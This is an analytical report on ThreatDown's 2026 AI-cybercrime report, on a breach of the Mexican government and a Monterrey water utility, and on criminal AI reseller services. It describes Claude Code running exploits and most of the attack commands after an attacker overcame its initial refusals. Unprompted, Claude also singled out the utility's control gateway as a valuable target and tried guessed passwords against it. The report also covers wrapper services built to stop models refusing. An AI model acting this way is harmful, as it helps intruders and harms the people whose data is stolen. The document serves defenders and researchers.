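# ThreatDown's July 2026 report on AI and cybercrime: its claims, cases and forecast

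## The ThreatDown report: what it says and who wrote it

ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, published around 21 July 2026, is a 22-page report on how criminals use AI to break into computer systems, steal data and deceive people. ThreatDown sells security software and monitoring services to businesses, and it wrote the report for the people who look after those businesses' computers. Its main message, printed on the cover, is that AI is changing how cybercrime works and organisations have six months to prepare. ThreatDown expects that by then criminals will probably be able to buy AI models that can find and attack unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

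ThreatDown grew out of Malwarebytes, which makes antivirus software for consumers. Techzine, in *Malwarebytes brings B2B security under spin-off ThreatDown*, described it as a separate firm for business customers, but the two have stayed close. ThreatDown still called itself the corporate business unit of Malwarebytes in February 2026, when it issued *Cybercrime Enters a Post-Human Future as AI Drives the Shift* (2026). By May it had become the "former" unit, although Malwarebytes (2026) announced that month that Chung Ip would be chief financial officer of both. ThreatDown says it concentrates on mid-sized companies and on managed service providers, which run computers for clients too small to do it themselves. No individual signs the report. The accompanying press release, *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026), quotes ThreatDown's general manager,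 Kendra Krause, and Shawn Dorsey, a senior director of its managed services.

### The argument

ThreatDown's report starts from the claim that AI agents became able to work for hours without supervision at the end of 2025. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps. An agent asked to arrange a trip could compare flights and fill in the booking form, while a plain chatbot would only suggest an itinerary. Office workers adopted the new agents quickly, and ThreatDown argues that criminals did the same. In the report's opening case, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, pointed out a Mexican water utility's control system to an intruder who had known nothing about industrial controls. The intruder tried to attack that system but failed.

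ThreatDown says criminals mostly use the same AI as everyone else. Frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time, power the assistants that many people use for everyday tasks such as drafting letters. Their developers use training and filters, which ThreatDown calls guardrails, to make the models refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a fake bank login page. Websites with names like WormGPT and Xanthorox offer criminals a way around these refusals. ThreatDown found that most of these sites sell a mainstream model with its guardrails bypassed, resell ordinary access at a markup, or take the customer's money and disappear. Models that criminals have trained from scratch are, in its judgement, extremely rare.

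A company that rents out access to an AI model can read users' requests and close their accounts. No company has that control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, run it on their own machine and alter it. CBS News, in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, describes the weights as the parameters that training adjusts and that represent what a model knows. ThreatDown counted thousands of open-weight models whose publishers advertise them as altered so that they no longer refuse requests. It argues that a criminal has little reason to pay for a subscription when such a model is free and runs offline.

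The report then turns to victims' habits. People add new abilities to AI agents by installing skills, which Infosecurity Magazine, in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026), describes as small functional components. ThreatDown compares them to apps on a phone. One skill lets an agent open Word documents, and another lets it book meetings. Criminals publish skills that steal passwords. Employees also use AI tools without their employer's approval or knowledge, for example by pasting a client's contract into a personal chatbot account to get a summary. This practice is known as shadow AI. ThreatDown says that every such account is one more login for a thief to steal, and that employers cannot protect accounts they don't know about.

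The second half of the report, headed "Cybercrime tomorrow", is about flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or procedure that makes use of it. Software makers fix the flaws they know about by releasing updates called patches. A known flaw stays open on a device until its owner installs the patch, and this delay is called the patch gap. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch because the software maker does not yet know about it.

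Good exploits have been scarce because finding flaws takes skill and time. ThreatDown argues that this scarcity is ending. Its main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. ThreatDown calls models about as capable "Mythos-class" and forecasts that they will reach criminal marketplaces within six months.

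ThreatDown gives little support for that figure. It cites the existing trade in rented and altered models, OpenAI's quick release of a rival model, and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that comparable Chinese models would be broadly available in 6 to 12 months, but it offers no calculation of its own. The chief executive's estimate dates from early May, so it covers roughly November 2026 to May 2027. ThreatDown's six months end within that range, in late January 2027, but its download page for *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) sets an earlier limit, the end of 2026. ThreatDown also varies in its confidence, calling the arrival "likely" in the executive summary, saying it "could" happen in the introduction, and putting it "perhaps" six months off in the conclusion.

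ThreatDown also argues that Mythos-class models could help criminals who never get hold of one. It expects defenders with these models to find far more flaws, and software makers to issue far more patches. Criminals can study a patch to learn which flaw it repairs, then write an exploit that works on every machine still without it. Organisations that already struggle with updates would fall further behind, leaving more of their systems exposed for longer.

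### The recommendations and the products

ThreatDown ends the report by advising readers to install patches quickly using automation, watch for intruders around the clock, and find the AI tools that employees use without permission. The executive summary replaces round-the-clock monitoring with advice to lock down "human and non-human identities", meaning people's accounts and the credentials that programs use to reach other programs.

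ThreatDown sells products or services for all of this. In November 2026 the menu on its website, above posts such as *Ransomware hit a US water plant, then spread to the local government* (2026), listed vulnerability assessment, patch management, managed detection and response (a service in which ThreatDown's analysts watch a customer's systems day and night), and identity threat detection. The advice on shadow AI is to use "AI detection and response", which is also the name of a ThreatDown product. On 23 July, the same month as the report, Tarre (2026) reported in *ThreatDown adds shadow AI & identity tracking tools* that the company had added an inventory of employees' AI applications and extended its identity monitoring to machine accounts. ThreatDown wrote in its announcement that the new features address "the exact threats" in the report. To download the report, readers fill in a form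 and agree to hear about products.

None of this makes the report wrong. Patching and monitoring are good advice that a company with nothing to sell would also give, and ThreatDown includes the AI inventory free for existing customers. Governments have also raised a similar alarm. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a law firm, recorded a rare joint statement of 22 June 2026 by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which warned that advanced AI models were likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*, put their time frame at "only months away". The statement supports the direction and rough urgency of ThreatDown's warning, but the report's specific numbers and its claim that Mythos-class models will be on sale to criminals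 by a given date still need their own sources.

### Whose evidence it is

ThreatDown did three pieces of research itself. In June 2026, its researchers examined the websites of four criminal AI services and used the sites' code and network records to identify the legitimate companies that supplied them. In early July, they searched Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable AI, for models with labels such as "uncensored" in their names, and found 6,644 distinct models with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown acknowledges in its notes on method that the publishers chose the labels and that it did not test how the models behave. The researchers also analysed malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the popular AI agent OpenClaw, including a fake guide to getting rich that led readers to password-stealing software.

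This work is useful, but it mostly describes what criminals can buy or download and what traps are already in place. ThreatDown does not count the victims. The company relies on other people's work for attacks that took place and for nearly everything about Mythos. Of the 29 notes in the report's appendix, 26 cite outside work.

| What ThreatDown reports | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
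| The intrusion at the Mexican water utility | Dragos, an industrial security company |
| Extortion and spying campaigns run through Claude | Anthropic |
| Malware that queries an AI model as it runs | Google |
| The first known zero-day exploit that criminals built with AI | Google |
| The extra cost of breaches that involve shadow AI | IBM |
| The share of employees who use personal AI accounts at work | Netskope, a cloud security company |
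| Mythos's discovery of flaws in major software | Anthropic |
| Mythos's takeover of a simulated company network | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body |

All of these organisations except the UK institute also have something to sell, and Anthropic was describing its own product. A reader who wants to know whether a claim holds therefore has to check what was measured in the source ThreatDown cites.

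The trade press did little of that checking. *AI Cybercrime Report Warns of Emerging AI-Powered Threats* (Underhill, 2026) summarised the report on 22 July as a warning that AI makes attacks "faster, smarter, and more accessible". It also misreported the forecast as six to twelve months, which is the Anthropic chief executive's range for Chinese models, not ThreatDown's for criminal markets. A day later, *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act* (Sivesind, 2026) called the report one of the year's most concrete assessments and said the six-month window "is real", without adding evidence. *AI Without Guardrails Is Driving a New Era of Cybercrime* (Alger, 2026) followed on 24 July.

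Sivesind and Alger both printed nearly identical comments from the same five executives at other security companies. None of the five discussed ThreatDown's figures. The most cautious, Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace, said some capabilities of new models "may not live up to early expectations", while others may matter more than people first thought.

### Two places where the text pulls against itself

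In its conclusion, ThreatDown says that everything in the report is real and that there are no "what ifs". It cites the water utility, the criminal marketplace, the zero-day exploit, the downloads and the poisoned skill, all of which did happen. But it leaves out the sale of Mythos-class models to criminals, which had not happened when ThreatDown wrote the report and is the whole reason for the deadline on the cover. The company was more candid in its launch post, *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026), where it wrote that what comes next "is where it gets uncertain".

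The other conflict is about novelty. ThreatDown calls malicious agent skills "an entirely new type of threat", but some pages later it says that AI "doesn't create new tactics". In the press release, ThreatDown instead says that AI does not change attackers' objectives, which is easier to defend. A poisoned skill is a new way to reach a victim, but the thief who plants one still wants passwords. Read that way, the report's two statements are compatible, though "entirely" is too strong.

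Sophos takes a position close to the milder statement. Its *AI Security 2026 Report* (2026) finds that attackers are carrying out familiar operations faster, and calls the evidence for wholly new types of attack "limited rather than absent". Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) goes further than ThreatDown or Sophos, arguing that AI no longer just helps attackers prepare but now runs the operation. All three companies sell protection against the same attackers, so commercial interest alone does not explain why some sound more alarmed than others.

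### Earlier forecasts

The July report is the second of its name. When the first appeared, on 14 May 2025, Malwarebytes said in *AI-Powered Cybercrime Surges as Hackers Embrace Generative and Autonomous AI* (2025) that criminals were using AI to create "entirely new forms of cyberattacks", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the later line about tactics. In the crimes it described, people were in charge and used AI as a tool. In one of them, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call in which every colleague was an AI-generated fake. For attacks that AI would run by itself, the company could cite only researchers' systems. ReaperAI and AutoAttacker were demonstrations, and Google's Big Sleep had found a real zero-day for defenders. By July 2026 the company could cite actual intrusions, and ThreatDown claimed credit for predicting them, writing in the launch post, "Last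 year, we said this was coming".

That is fair about the direction, but less so about the timing. In February 2025 the company announced its annual survey of threats under the title *Agentic AI Will Revolutionize Cybercrime in 2025* (2025), but agents did not do so that year. In the summary of the next survey, *The Dawn of Machine-Scale Cybercrime* (2026), ThreatDown reported that people at keyboards had dominated attacks on businesses in 2025, using stolen passwords and the victims' own administrative software, with little or no malware. One ThreatDown analyst, quoted in the full *2026 State of Malware* (2026), had not seen a malware infection in five months. The first confirmed cases of AI agents carrying out complex break-ins with little human help came only towards the end of 2025.

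ThreatDown repeated the forecast for the following year, writing in a February 2026 press release that AI had gained a foothold in cybercrime in 2025 and would "dominate" it in 2026. That September, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) reviewed the first half of the year and found that most AI-enabled activity still added to existing methods and had not replaced them with fully autonomous operations. In both forecasts, ThreatDown was right about what was coming but expected it to take over sooner than the evidence supports. However, two forecasts are a small sample, and Recorded Future's review covered only half of 2026.

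## The Mexican government breach and the Monterrey water utility

The water utility in ThreatDown's opening case serves the Monterrey metropolitan area in northern Mexico. Only the attempt on the utility's control systems failed, though ThreatDown writes that the breach "ultimately failed". The same intruder broke into at least eight other public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 and took enormous numbers of tax, civil, property and medical records.

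Two security companies supplied most of the evidence. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, uncovered the campaign and published a technical report on 10 April 2026. Dragos studied the utility intrusion at Gambit's request and published its analysis in May.

### How the campaign came to light

Gambit found the campaign because the attacker had left the evidence in the open. Its researchers were trying out new ways to observe hackers online when they came across traces of several attacks, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). One set of files contained long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Gambit also recovered the attacker's scripts and a record of the commands Claude had run.

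The Mexican breach left a forensic record, which makes it easier to check than most cases. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude for spying. Anthropic released no technical traces with that disclosure, and some independent researchers disputed its account.

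Trend Micro also reached the attacker's files. For *Vibe Hacking*, its researchers examined a poorly secured server that the attacker used to control hacked machines, and they too found conversations with Claude. They compared their technical traces with published ones and concluded that this was the same group. The two companies may have read some of the same files, but the match is still valuable because Gambit, which announced the breach together with its own public launch and $61 million in funding, had a reason to seek attention.

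SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a detailed summary of Gambit's technical report, dates the preparations back to November 2025. By the first major operation in late December, the attacker had a structured project with prewritten prompts. Trend Micro's files show that the attacker then broke into six government bodies in nine days, from 27 December to 4 January. Gambit first thought the campaign had lasted about a month, but its technical report puts its end in mid-February.

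Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. SOCRadar and Check Point Research describe a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. Gambit said in February that it did not believe a foreign government was involved.

### The victims and their records

Gambit's technical report covers nine organisations. SOCRadar lists what the attacker took from each or gained access to:

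| Organisation | Data taken or access gained |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority (SAT) | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records, access to 305 servers |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records, thousands of employees' logins |
| State of Mexico government | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims, access to the state's virtual servers |
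| National electoral institute (INE) | 13,800 voter-card records, with tens of millions more estimated to be within reach |
| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 records of suppliers' bids |
| Tamaulipas state government | Access to the system that manages staff accounts |
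| Mexico City health department | Access to an email server |

Other accounts give ten or eleven victims. Gambit's early count was at least ten agencies, one of them a financial institution, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026). SOCRadar's list of nine has no financial institution, so Gambit probably dropped it or could not confirm it. Dragos's download page for *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts eleven government organisations plus the utility, for a total of twelve. Dragos may have included bodies that Gambit left out, but that is a guess.

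Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so 195 million taxpayer records cannot mean 195 million living taxpayers. A tax register would normally also include companies and people who have died. Gambit's phrase "195 million identities", which Live Science quotes, is therefore misleading as a count of people affected. Live Science also gives a total of "295 civil records", which probably omits the word "million" and would still not match SOCRadar's 220 million. For the electoral institute, more than a thousand times as much data was within reach as was taken.

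Besides copying files, the attacker built a service at the tax authority that looked up taxpayers' details in the live systems, and used it to forge tax certificates with real, current data. Thomson Reuters adds that the attacker targeted the private keys behind Mexico's electronic signature, which a thief could use to sign documents in someone else's name. These actions point towards identity fraud. Check Point Research calls the campaign financially motivated, but Gambit said in February that it did not know what, if anything, the attacker had done with the stolen identities.

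### The work that Claude and GPT-4.1 did

The attacker used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for different jobs. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which can run commands as well as write them, did most of the hands-on work. It looked for weaknesses, wrote and corrected exploits, and helped the attacker gain wider control of each machine. SOCRadar reports 20 exploits, each for a different publicly catalogued flaw, and more than 400 attack scripts. Claude once revised a failing script eight times in seven minutes.

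Over 34 sessions, the attacker entered 1,088 prompts and Claude ran 5,317 commands in response, or about five per prompt. Gambit estimates that Claude ran about 75% of the remote commands on victims' systems. However, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) notes that the attacker hacked into several of the organisations manually.

Claude at first asked for evidence that the work was authorised, declined to write certain tools, and in one exchange called instructions to delete logs and hide the command history "red flags". The attacker overcame these safeguards, and about 40 minutes after the first refusal Claude had code running on a live government server, though it kept refusing some requests throughout the campaign.

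The attacker used a program to collect settings, passwords and lists of running software from 305 servers inside the tax authority and send them to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which turned them into 2,597 reports. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the reports showed the operator which internal targets to attack next and which credentials to use. The attacker then fed the reports back to Claude. Reviewing data from hundreds of servers is slow and would normally take several people, so automating that work was probably as important to the scale of the theft as the exploits were.

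### The AI companies' response and the agencies' denials

An Anthropic representative told Claims Journal that the company had investigated Gambit's findings, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. The company also uses examples of such misuse to improve Claude, and the representative said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that could disrupt misuse.

OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts, but said its tools had refused to help. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports. OpenAI made the statement in February, before Gambit published the technical details, and may have meant only requests that openly asked for help with hacking. A request to summarise a server's settings looks much like routine system administration.

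Several of the Mexican bodies denied the breach. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the Jalisco government said only federal networks had been affected. The tax authority did not comment at first, but SC Media reported that it had also dismissed the claims. Mexican officials had said in December that they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but did not make clear whether these were part of the same campaign.

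The electoral institute's denial is the easiest to reconcile with Gambit's findings, since an organisation could overlook the loss of 13,800 records. Jalisco's denial directly contradicts them, because Gambit reported that the attacker had hidden malicious software in systems across 20 state agencies. The account bans confirm that someone tried to use the models in this way, and Trend Micro's files confirm that the attacker got into six government bodies and stole data from some of them. Together these are good reason to believe that the campaign happened and succeeded, but the exact number of records taken from each agency depends on Gambit's reading of the attacker's files.

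### Inside the water utility

A water company's office network, usually called IT, handles email, invoices and customers' accounts. Its operational technology, or OT, monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps and valves. An intruder in the office network can steal data, but one who reaches the OT might be able to interrupt the water supply. Companies therefore try to keep the two apart, although some data usually has to pass between them so managers can see how the plant is running.

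According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker got into the Monterrey utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server running vNode, a product that passes data between industrial equipment and office systems and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. Although the attacker had not mentioned industrial systems, Claude identified the server as a gateway to them and rated it a valuable target.

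Claude then examined the gateway's login page and found that a single password protected it. It studied the manufacturer's documentation, listed default passwords and others based on the utility's details, and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos saw no evidence that the attacker had breached the OT. A successful login might have let the attacker see the plant's equipment and perhaps control some of it, but Dragos could not observe how much access it would have given.

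Dragos based its account on more than 350 artifacts, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The largest was a 17,000-line program that Claude wrote and named "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". Its 49 modules covered most of what an intruder does after getting in, such as mapping the network, collecting passwords and copying databases. Dragos found that the modules used publicly available techniques. The program is probably the 17,550-line tool that, according to Live Science, sent the stolen server data to OpenAI's model.

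The utility's office network fared worse than its control systems. Dragos calls the compromise there significant, but SOCRadar writes that the attacker tried several ways of spreading further and that the utility's systems withstood these attempts. Both accounts can be true if the attacker gained a firm hold on part of the network but could not extend it. The attacker took about 8,500 records from the utility, far fewer than from the tax authority.

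### How much expertise Claude supplied

Dragos concluded that the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of OT and that Claude provided that knowledge. It also concluded that the attack contained nothing new and that current AI models do not offer novel capabilities against industrial systems. Both can be true, because public knowledge is of little use to a person who does not know to look for it. Anyone can look up vNode on the manufacturer's website, but an intruder interested in identity records would first have to notice the name among the many systems on an office network and suspect that it mattered, as Claude did without being asked.

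Claude showed a more limited kind of expertise in Monterrey than some commentators have inferred. It identified a gateway, read its documentation and guessed passwords, which a competent office-network intruder could also have done once someone had explained what the server was. To disrupt the water supply, the attacker would still have had to learn which equipment the gateway reached and what would happen if its settings changed. The attack ended before Claude's knowledge of those matters was tested. The case therefore does not establish that attackers no longer need specialised knowledge of industrial systems, a claim made to Cybersecurity Dive by Ari Ben Am, a fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank.

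The attacker was capable in other respects. They prepared for weeks, ran their own servers and broke into some victims without AI. Trend Micro found that they used Claude mainly as an assistant, watched what it did, and interrupted it when it went off course. But SOCRadar notes that they also asked Claude to explain systems they did not understand and then carried on with the attack. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can help a capable intruder attack unfamiliar systems, but weaker evidence for ThreatDown's broader claim that AI lets people with little skill carry out serious attacks.

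Claude picked out the gateway by itself, but it did so during a survey that a person had ordered, in a network the attacker had already entered. Dragos made a similar distinction in May 2026, writing that fear and hype had surrounded the idea of autonomous AI compromising and disrupting infrastructure, and that its investigations of real attacks on industrial systems had not found that level of capability in use.

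The evidence for a gain in speed is stronger. Claude identified the gateway within hours of gaining access to the office network. A separate program for controlling hacked machines went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days. Dragos judges that Claude reduced days or weeks of tool-building to hours. This is an experienced analyst's estimate, since nobody carried out the same intrusion without AI for comparison, but the time stamps on the attacker's files give it some support.

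Dragos's most worrying argument is that AI could lead more criminals to attack industrial systems. Many more criminals break into office networks than target industrial systems, and most of them have no reason to recognise a control gateway. If their AI tools identify one and suggest a way in, some will try it, and water utilities would then face attackers who had never set out to target them. The reasoning is convincing, but Monterrey is only one example, and Dragos itself describes it as an early observation.

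### The defences that would have mattered

Most of the weaknesses in this campaign were ordinary. The attacker's exploits targeted flaws that were already public, and some of the victims ran software that its makers no longer supported. Installing the available patches, and replacing or isolating the systems that could not be patched, would have removed many of the openings. In Michoacán, the attacker found passwords stored in readable form. Valverde (2026), in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*, also pointed to poor credential management.

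SOCRadar attributes the utility's resistance to better patching and maintenance, more careful handling of passwords, and a setting that makes Windows machines verify the messages they exchange, which prevents some forms of impersonation. Trend Micro found that elsewhere in the campaign, too, the AI agent could not find a route from one machine to the next where victims had configured their systems well, and the attack stalled.

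The gateway itself was less well protected. The attacker failed to guess its password, but the login page had no other protection and could be reached from the office network. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, would have made guessing passwords largely pointless. Separating the two networks more strictly might have kept the attacker from reaching the page at all.

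Dragos also concludes that prevention alone will become less effective and that companies need to monitor activity inside their OT networks. Dragos sells that kind of monitoring, and prevention worked at Monterrey. But the rest of the campaign partly supports the advice. The attacker was active for weeks, took a great deal of data and was exposed by their own carelessness. Check Point Research found that attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, not the victims' own defences, had revealed every operation in its spring review. That finding probably understates how often victims' defences work, since an organisation that stops an intruder early has little reason to publish the fact.

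### Later campaigns in the region

The account bans did not end this kind of attack in Latin America. In early 2026 CloudSEK, another security company, found an attacker's tools in an open directory on a server. It named the campaign Operation Escaneo and confirmed at least five victims, mainly in Mexico. The attackers had taken more than 1.3 million personal records from one transport company. CloudSEK attributed the operation with medium confidence to Mexican Mafia, a group that claimed a series of breaches at Mexican public bodies in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the link is tentative because some of the supposed victims had disputed the group's earlier claims.

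CloudSEK saw overlaps with the breach Gambit described, but noted that nobody had attributed that breach to Mexican Mafia. The overlaps could mean that the same people were involved, or that others had copied their methods.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed the same operation through to June 2026. Its list of targets includes Mexican federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42 describes only the theft of data and mentions no attempt on the utilities' control systems, so the choice of targets doesn't necessarily bear out Dragos's warning about intruders turning towards OT. A thief may want only the customer and supplier records that water companies hold.

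Trend Micro and Unit 42 also describe attacks on Brazilian financial companies that used similar tools. Trend Micro believes a separate, Portuguese-speaking group was responsible. If so, at least two groups in the region arrived at much the same way of working with AI within a few months.

In an April break-in described by Unit 42, the attackers tried repeatedly to copy the files that hold a network's passwords. They succeeded only after working through a series of numbered scripts, each fixing faults in the one before. Unit 42 takes this as a sign that an AI model was writing the fixes. Human programmers also number their drafts, but the researchers found an interface for querying AI models on one of the attackers' servers, which makes the inference more plausible.

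CloudSEK had judged the operation disciplined and well resourced based on its tools. Unit 42 had a lower opinion of the operators, who used AI to repair their scripts but left their server, including the prompts they had typed, open to anyone on the internet.

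## Criminal AI services and the models they resell

The attacker in the Mexican campaign used Claude and GPT-4.1 through accounts with Anthropic and OpenAI, and lost those accounts once the companies learned of the attacks. Other criminals use middlemen, who sell access to an AI model under a different name and promise that it will answer anything. ThreatDown examined four such services in June 2026: WormGPT, Kriminal, DadGPT and Xanthorox.

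### The four storefronts

ThreatDown found criminal AI services on the open web, listed in Google's search results. They have price lists, login buttons and checkouts, and some are marketed as having an innocent purpose. WormGPT is advertised as an "Ethical Hacking AI" for security professionals and Xanthorox as a development platform, but ThreatDown considers such labels camouflage. The report does not describe what DadGPT offers.

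Kriminal makes less effort to look respectable, promising "No filters, no guardrails" on its homepage. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August 2026, examines the site in more detail. Kriminal's plans range from free to $99 a month, and the cheapest paid plan costs $12.99 for about 200 messages. It also sells single jobs, such as compiling a file on a person from public sources, which costs 55 to 90 cents.

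The $99 plan adds four specialised assistants. ThreatDown's claim that Kriminal's own engineers named the criminal intent in their code is only partly true. One assistant's tagline does include "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving up information or access. Another offers "asset tracing" and analysis of "money flows". ThreatDown translates this as money laundering, but fraud investigators trace assets too.

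According to ThreatDown, most services that are not outright frauds are wrappers or resellers. A wrapper passes the customer's request to a mainstream model with extra instructions meant to stop the model from refusing. A reseller passes the request on through an API, which lets one program use another company's service. A reseller's customers still face the model's normal safeguards, but they do not have to open an account in their own name. ThreatDown classes Kriminal as both a wrapper and a reseller.

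Some frauds deliver just enough to look genuine. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login-security company Okta, describes a seller who charged $40 for an account with an AI video service. The seller provided a username and password that appeared to work and falsely said that the free trial would turn into a paid membership. BreachForums, a forum for criminals, had already banned the seller for cheating so many customers.

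### How ThreatDown traced the suppliers

ThreatDown collected publicly available technical information about the four storefronts' websites. A visitor's browser has to download the code that runs a page, and this code can contain the names of outside services. Many sites also send a security header that lists the outside addresses the browser may contact while the page is open. Public network records identify the companies that direct traffic to a site, and the site's encryption certificate shows who issued it and when.

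Kriminal's code was unusually informative. It included a list of suppliers, each with a link to the page where Kriminal's operators top up their credit. Together with the network records, it gave ThreatDown most of the supply chain:

| Supplier | What it provides to Kriminal |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Computers that run the website |
| Cloudflare | Delivery of the website to visitors |
| xAI | Grok, listed as the main model for all chats |
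| Anthropic | Claude, offered for long documents |
| OpenRouter | A connection to other models, including Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 |
| Tavily | Live web search |
| NowPayments | Payment in cryptocurrency |

These companies provide different services. Cloudflare and Vercel, a web host that also appears in ThreatDown's survey, help put pages online, as they do for millions of lawful businesses. Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek make the models that a storefront's customers pay to use. Google Cloud and Alibaba both rent out computers and sell access to models, so a reader can't tell from their names alone which of the two a storefront buys. Meta, which is also on ThreatDown's chart, publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, so a storefront can use one without Meta handling the request.

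The distinction between hosts and model makers matters most for Xanthorox. According to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, its developer says the service runs custom-built models on dedicated servers and depends on no outside AI company. That claim could still be true if Cloudflare only delivered the service's web pages. A model supplier's name in the site's code would be much stronger evidence against it. ThreatDown's press release blurs this difference by giving one list of hosts and model makers for all four services.

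### What the method can and cannot show

ThreatDown's method is good at showing which companies' services a website contacts, because the operators cannot hide everything a browser needs. It reveals less about what happens after a customer sends a question, because the site's own server normally forwards the question to a model and outsiders can't see where it goes. The public code may also list suppliers that the operators have dropped or never connected.

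ThreatDown therefore asked Kriminal's chatbot which model it was, and it answered Grok 4, made by xAI. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats this answer as a second, independent line of evidence. But it is not fully independent, because Kriminal's operators control both the code and the chatbot. The two also do not quite match, since the code lists only versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown itself calls the chatbot's answers suggestive.

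The Grok finding is still convincing because Kriminal's operators, who could have faked the evidence, had no reason to. It contradicts their claim to customers on a cybercrime network that the product is "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". The evidence for Claude is weaker because, as SecureWorld points out, it comes from the code alone, which does not show how Kriminal gets access to Claude.

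This weakens ThreatDown's claim that criminals can buy frontier AI for $12.99 a month. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, and the listed versions of Mistral Large and Llama date from late 2024. By August 2026 none of them was among the most capable models available. Claude might be, depending on the version, but the evidence that Kriminal resells it is the weakest. The evidence shows only that Kriminal sells an older mainstream model with instructions not to refuse.

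A list of suppliers also doesn't show how many customers a service has or what they do with it. Kriminal claims on its homepage to have more than 2,300 active users and more than 18,400 messages. Nobody has confirmed these numbers, but even if they are right, they average about eight messages per user, which suggests that most people tried the service and left. At Kriminal's basic rate of 10 cents a message, that would bring in about $1,840. Subscriptions may bring in more, but the figures don't point to a large business.

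### From WormGPT to Kriminal

The first WormGPT appeared in 2023. Its creator shut it down that August after it drew attention from the press and the police, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market study by another security company. FraudGPT, which appeared around the same time, cost a few hundred dollars a month and offered help with every stage of a fraud, from fake web pages to scripts for scammers.

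The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original product ended. In February 2025 someone using the name "keanu" advertised an uncensored chatbot on BreachForums, and researchers at Cato Networks concluded that it was Grok with added instructions. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that the Cato researchers traced a second tool to a model from the French company Mistral. Rapid7 found that the newer WormGPTs share no code with the original and now treats the name as a generic label for AI that doesn't refuse requests.

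Xanthorox followed in spring 2025. Its developer did not hide either, and had a page on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, according to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*. Xanthorox was advertised as having its own model, for $300 a month, but Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* calls it "a case study in misdirection". KawaiiGPT, a free program, appeared in November 2025. Trend Micro found that it relied on commercial models from DeepSeek, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot.

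Over three years, several research teams investigated these brands and repeatedly found other companies' models behind them. Their findings are stronger evidence than ThreatDown's own survey of four websites for its slogan that the criminal AI market rents its intelligence.

Researchers disagree more about how mature the market is. Trellix, also a security company, describes commercial services with price tiers, support channels, regular updates and sometimes customer reviews. Rapid7 also saw subscriptions and support channels, but considers the market volatile and full of hype, with many short-lived brands and some outright scams. It warns that advertised prices are only a rough guide. A price list and a support channel are easy to set up, so they are poor evidence that a service works or will exist in six months.

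### What criminals use them for

Rapid7 found that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work. They use it to draft deceptive emails, research targets, fix faulty code, forge documents, translate messages to victims and sort through stolen data. Rapid7 considers fully autonomous hacking possible, but found that attackers had adopted it less than people expected. The study also describes a few specialised tools, such as BruteForceAI, which uses a language model to analyse login forms so that an attacker can make fewer, better-aimed login attempts.

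The study is based on what sellers offer and how they advertise it, and does not count customers or tasks. Its conclusion agrees with what Google observed as an AI supplier. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that attackers had become more productive in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

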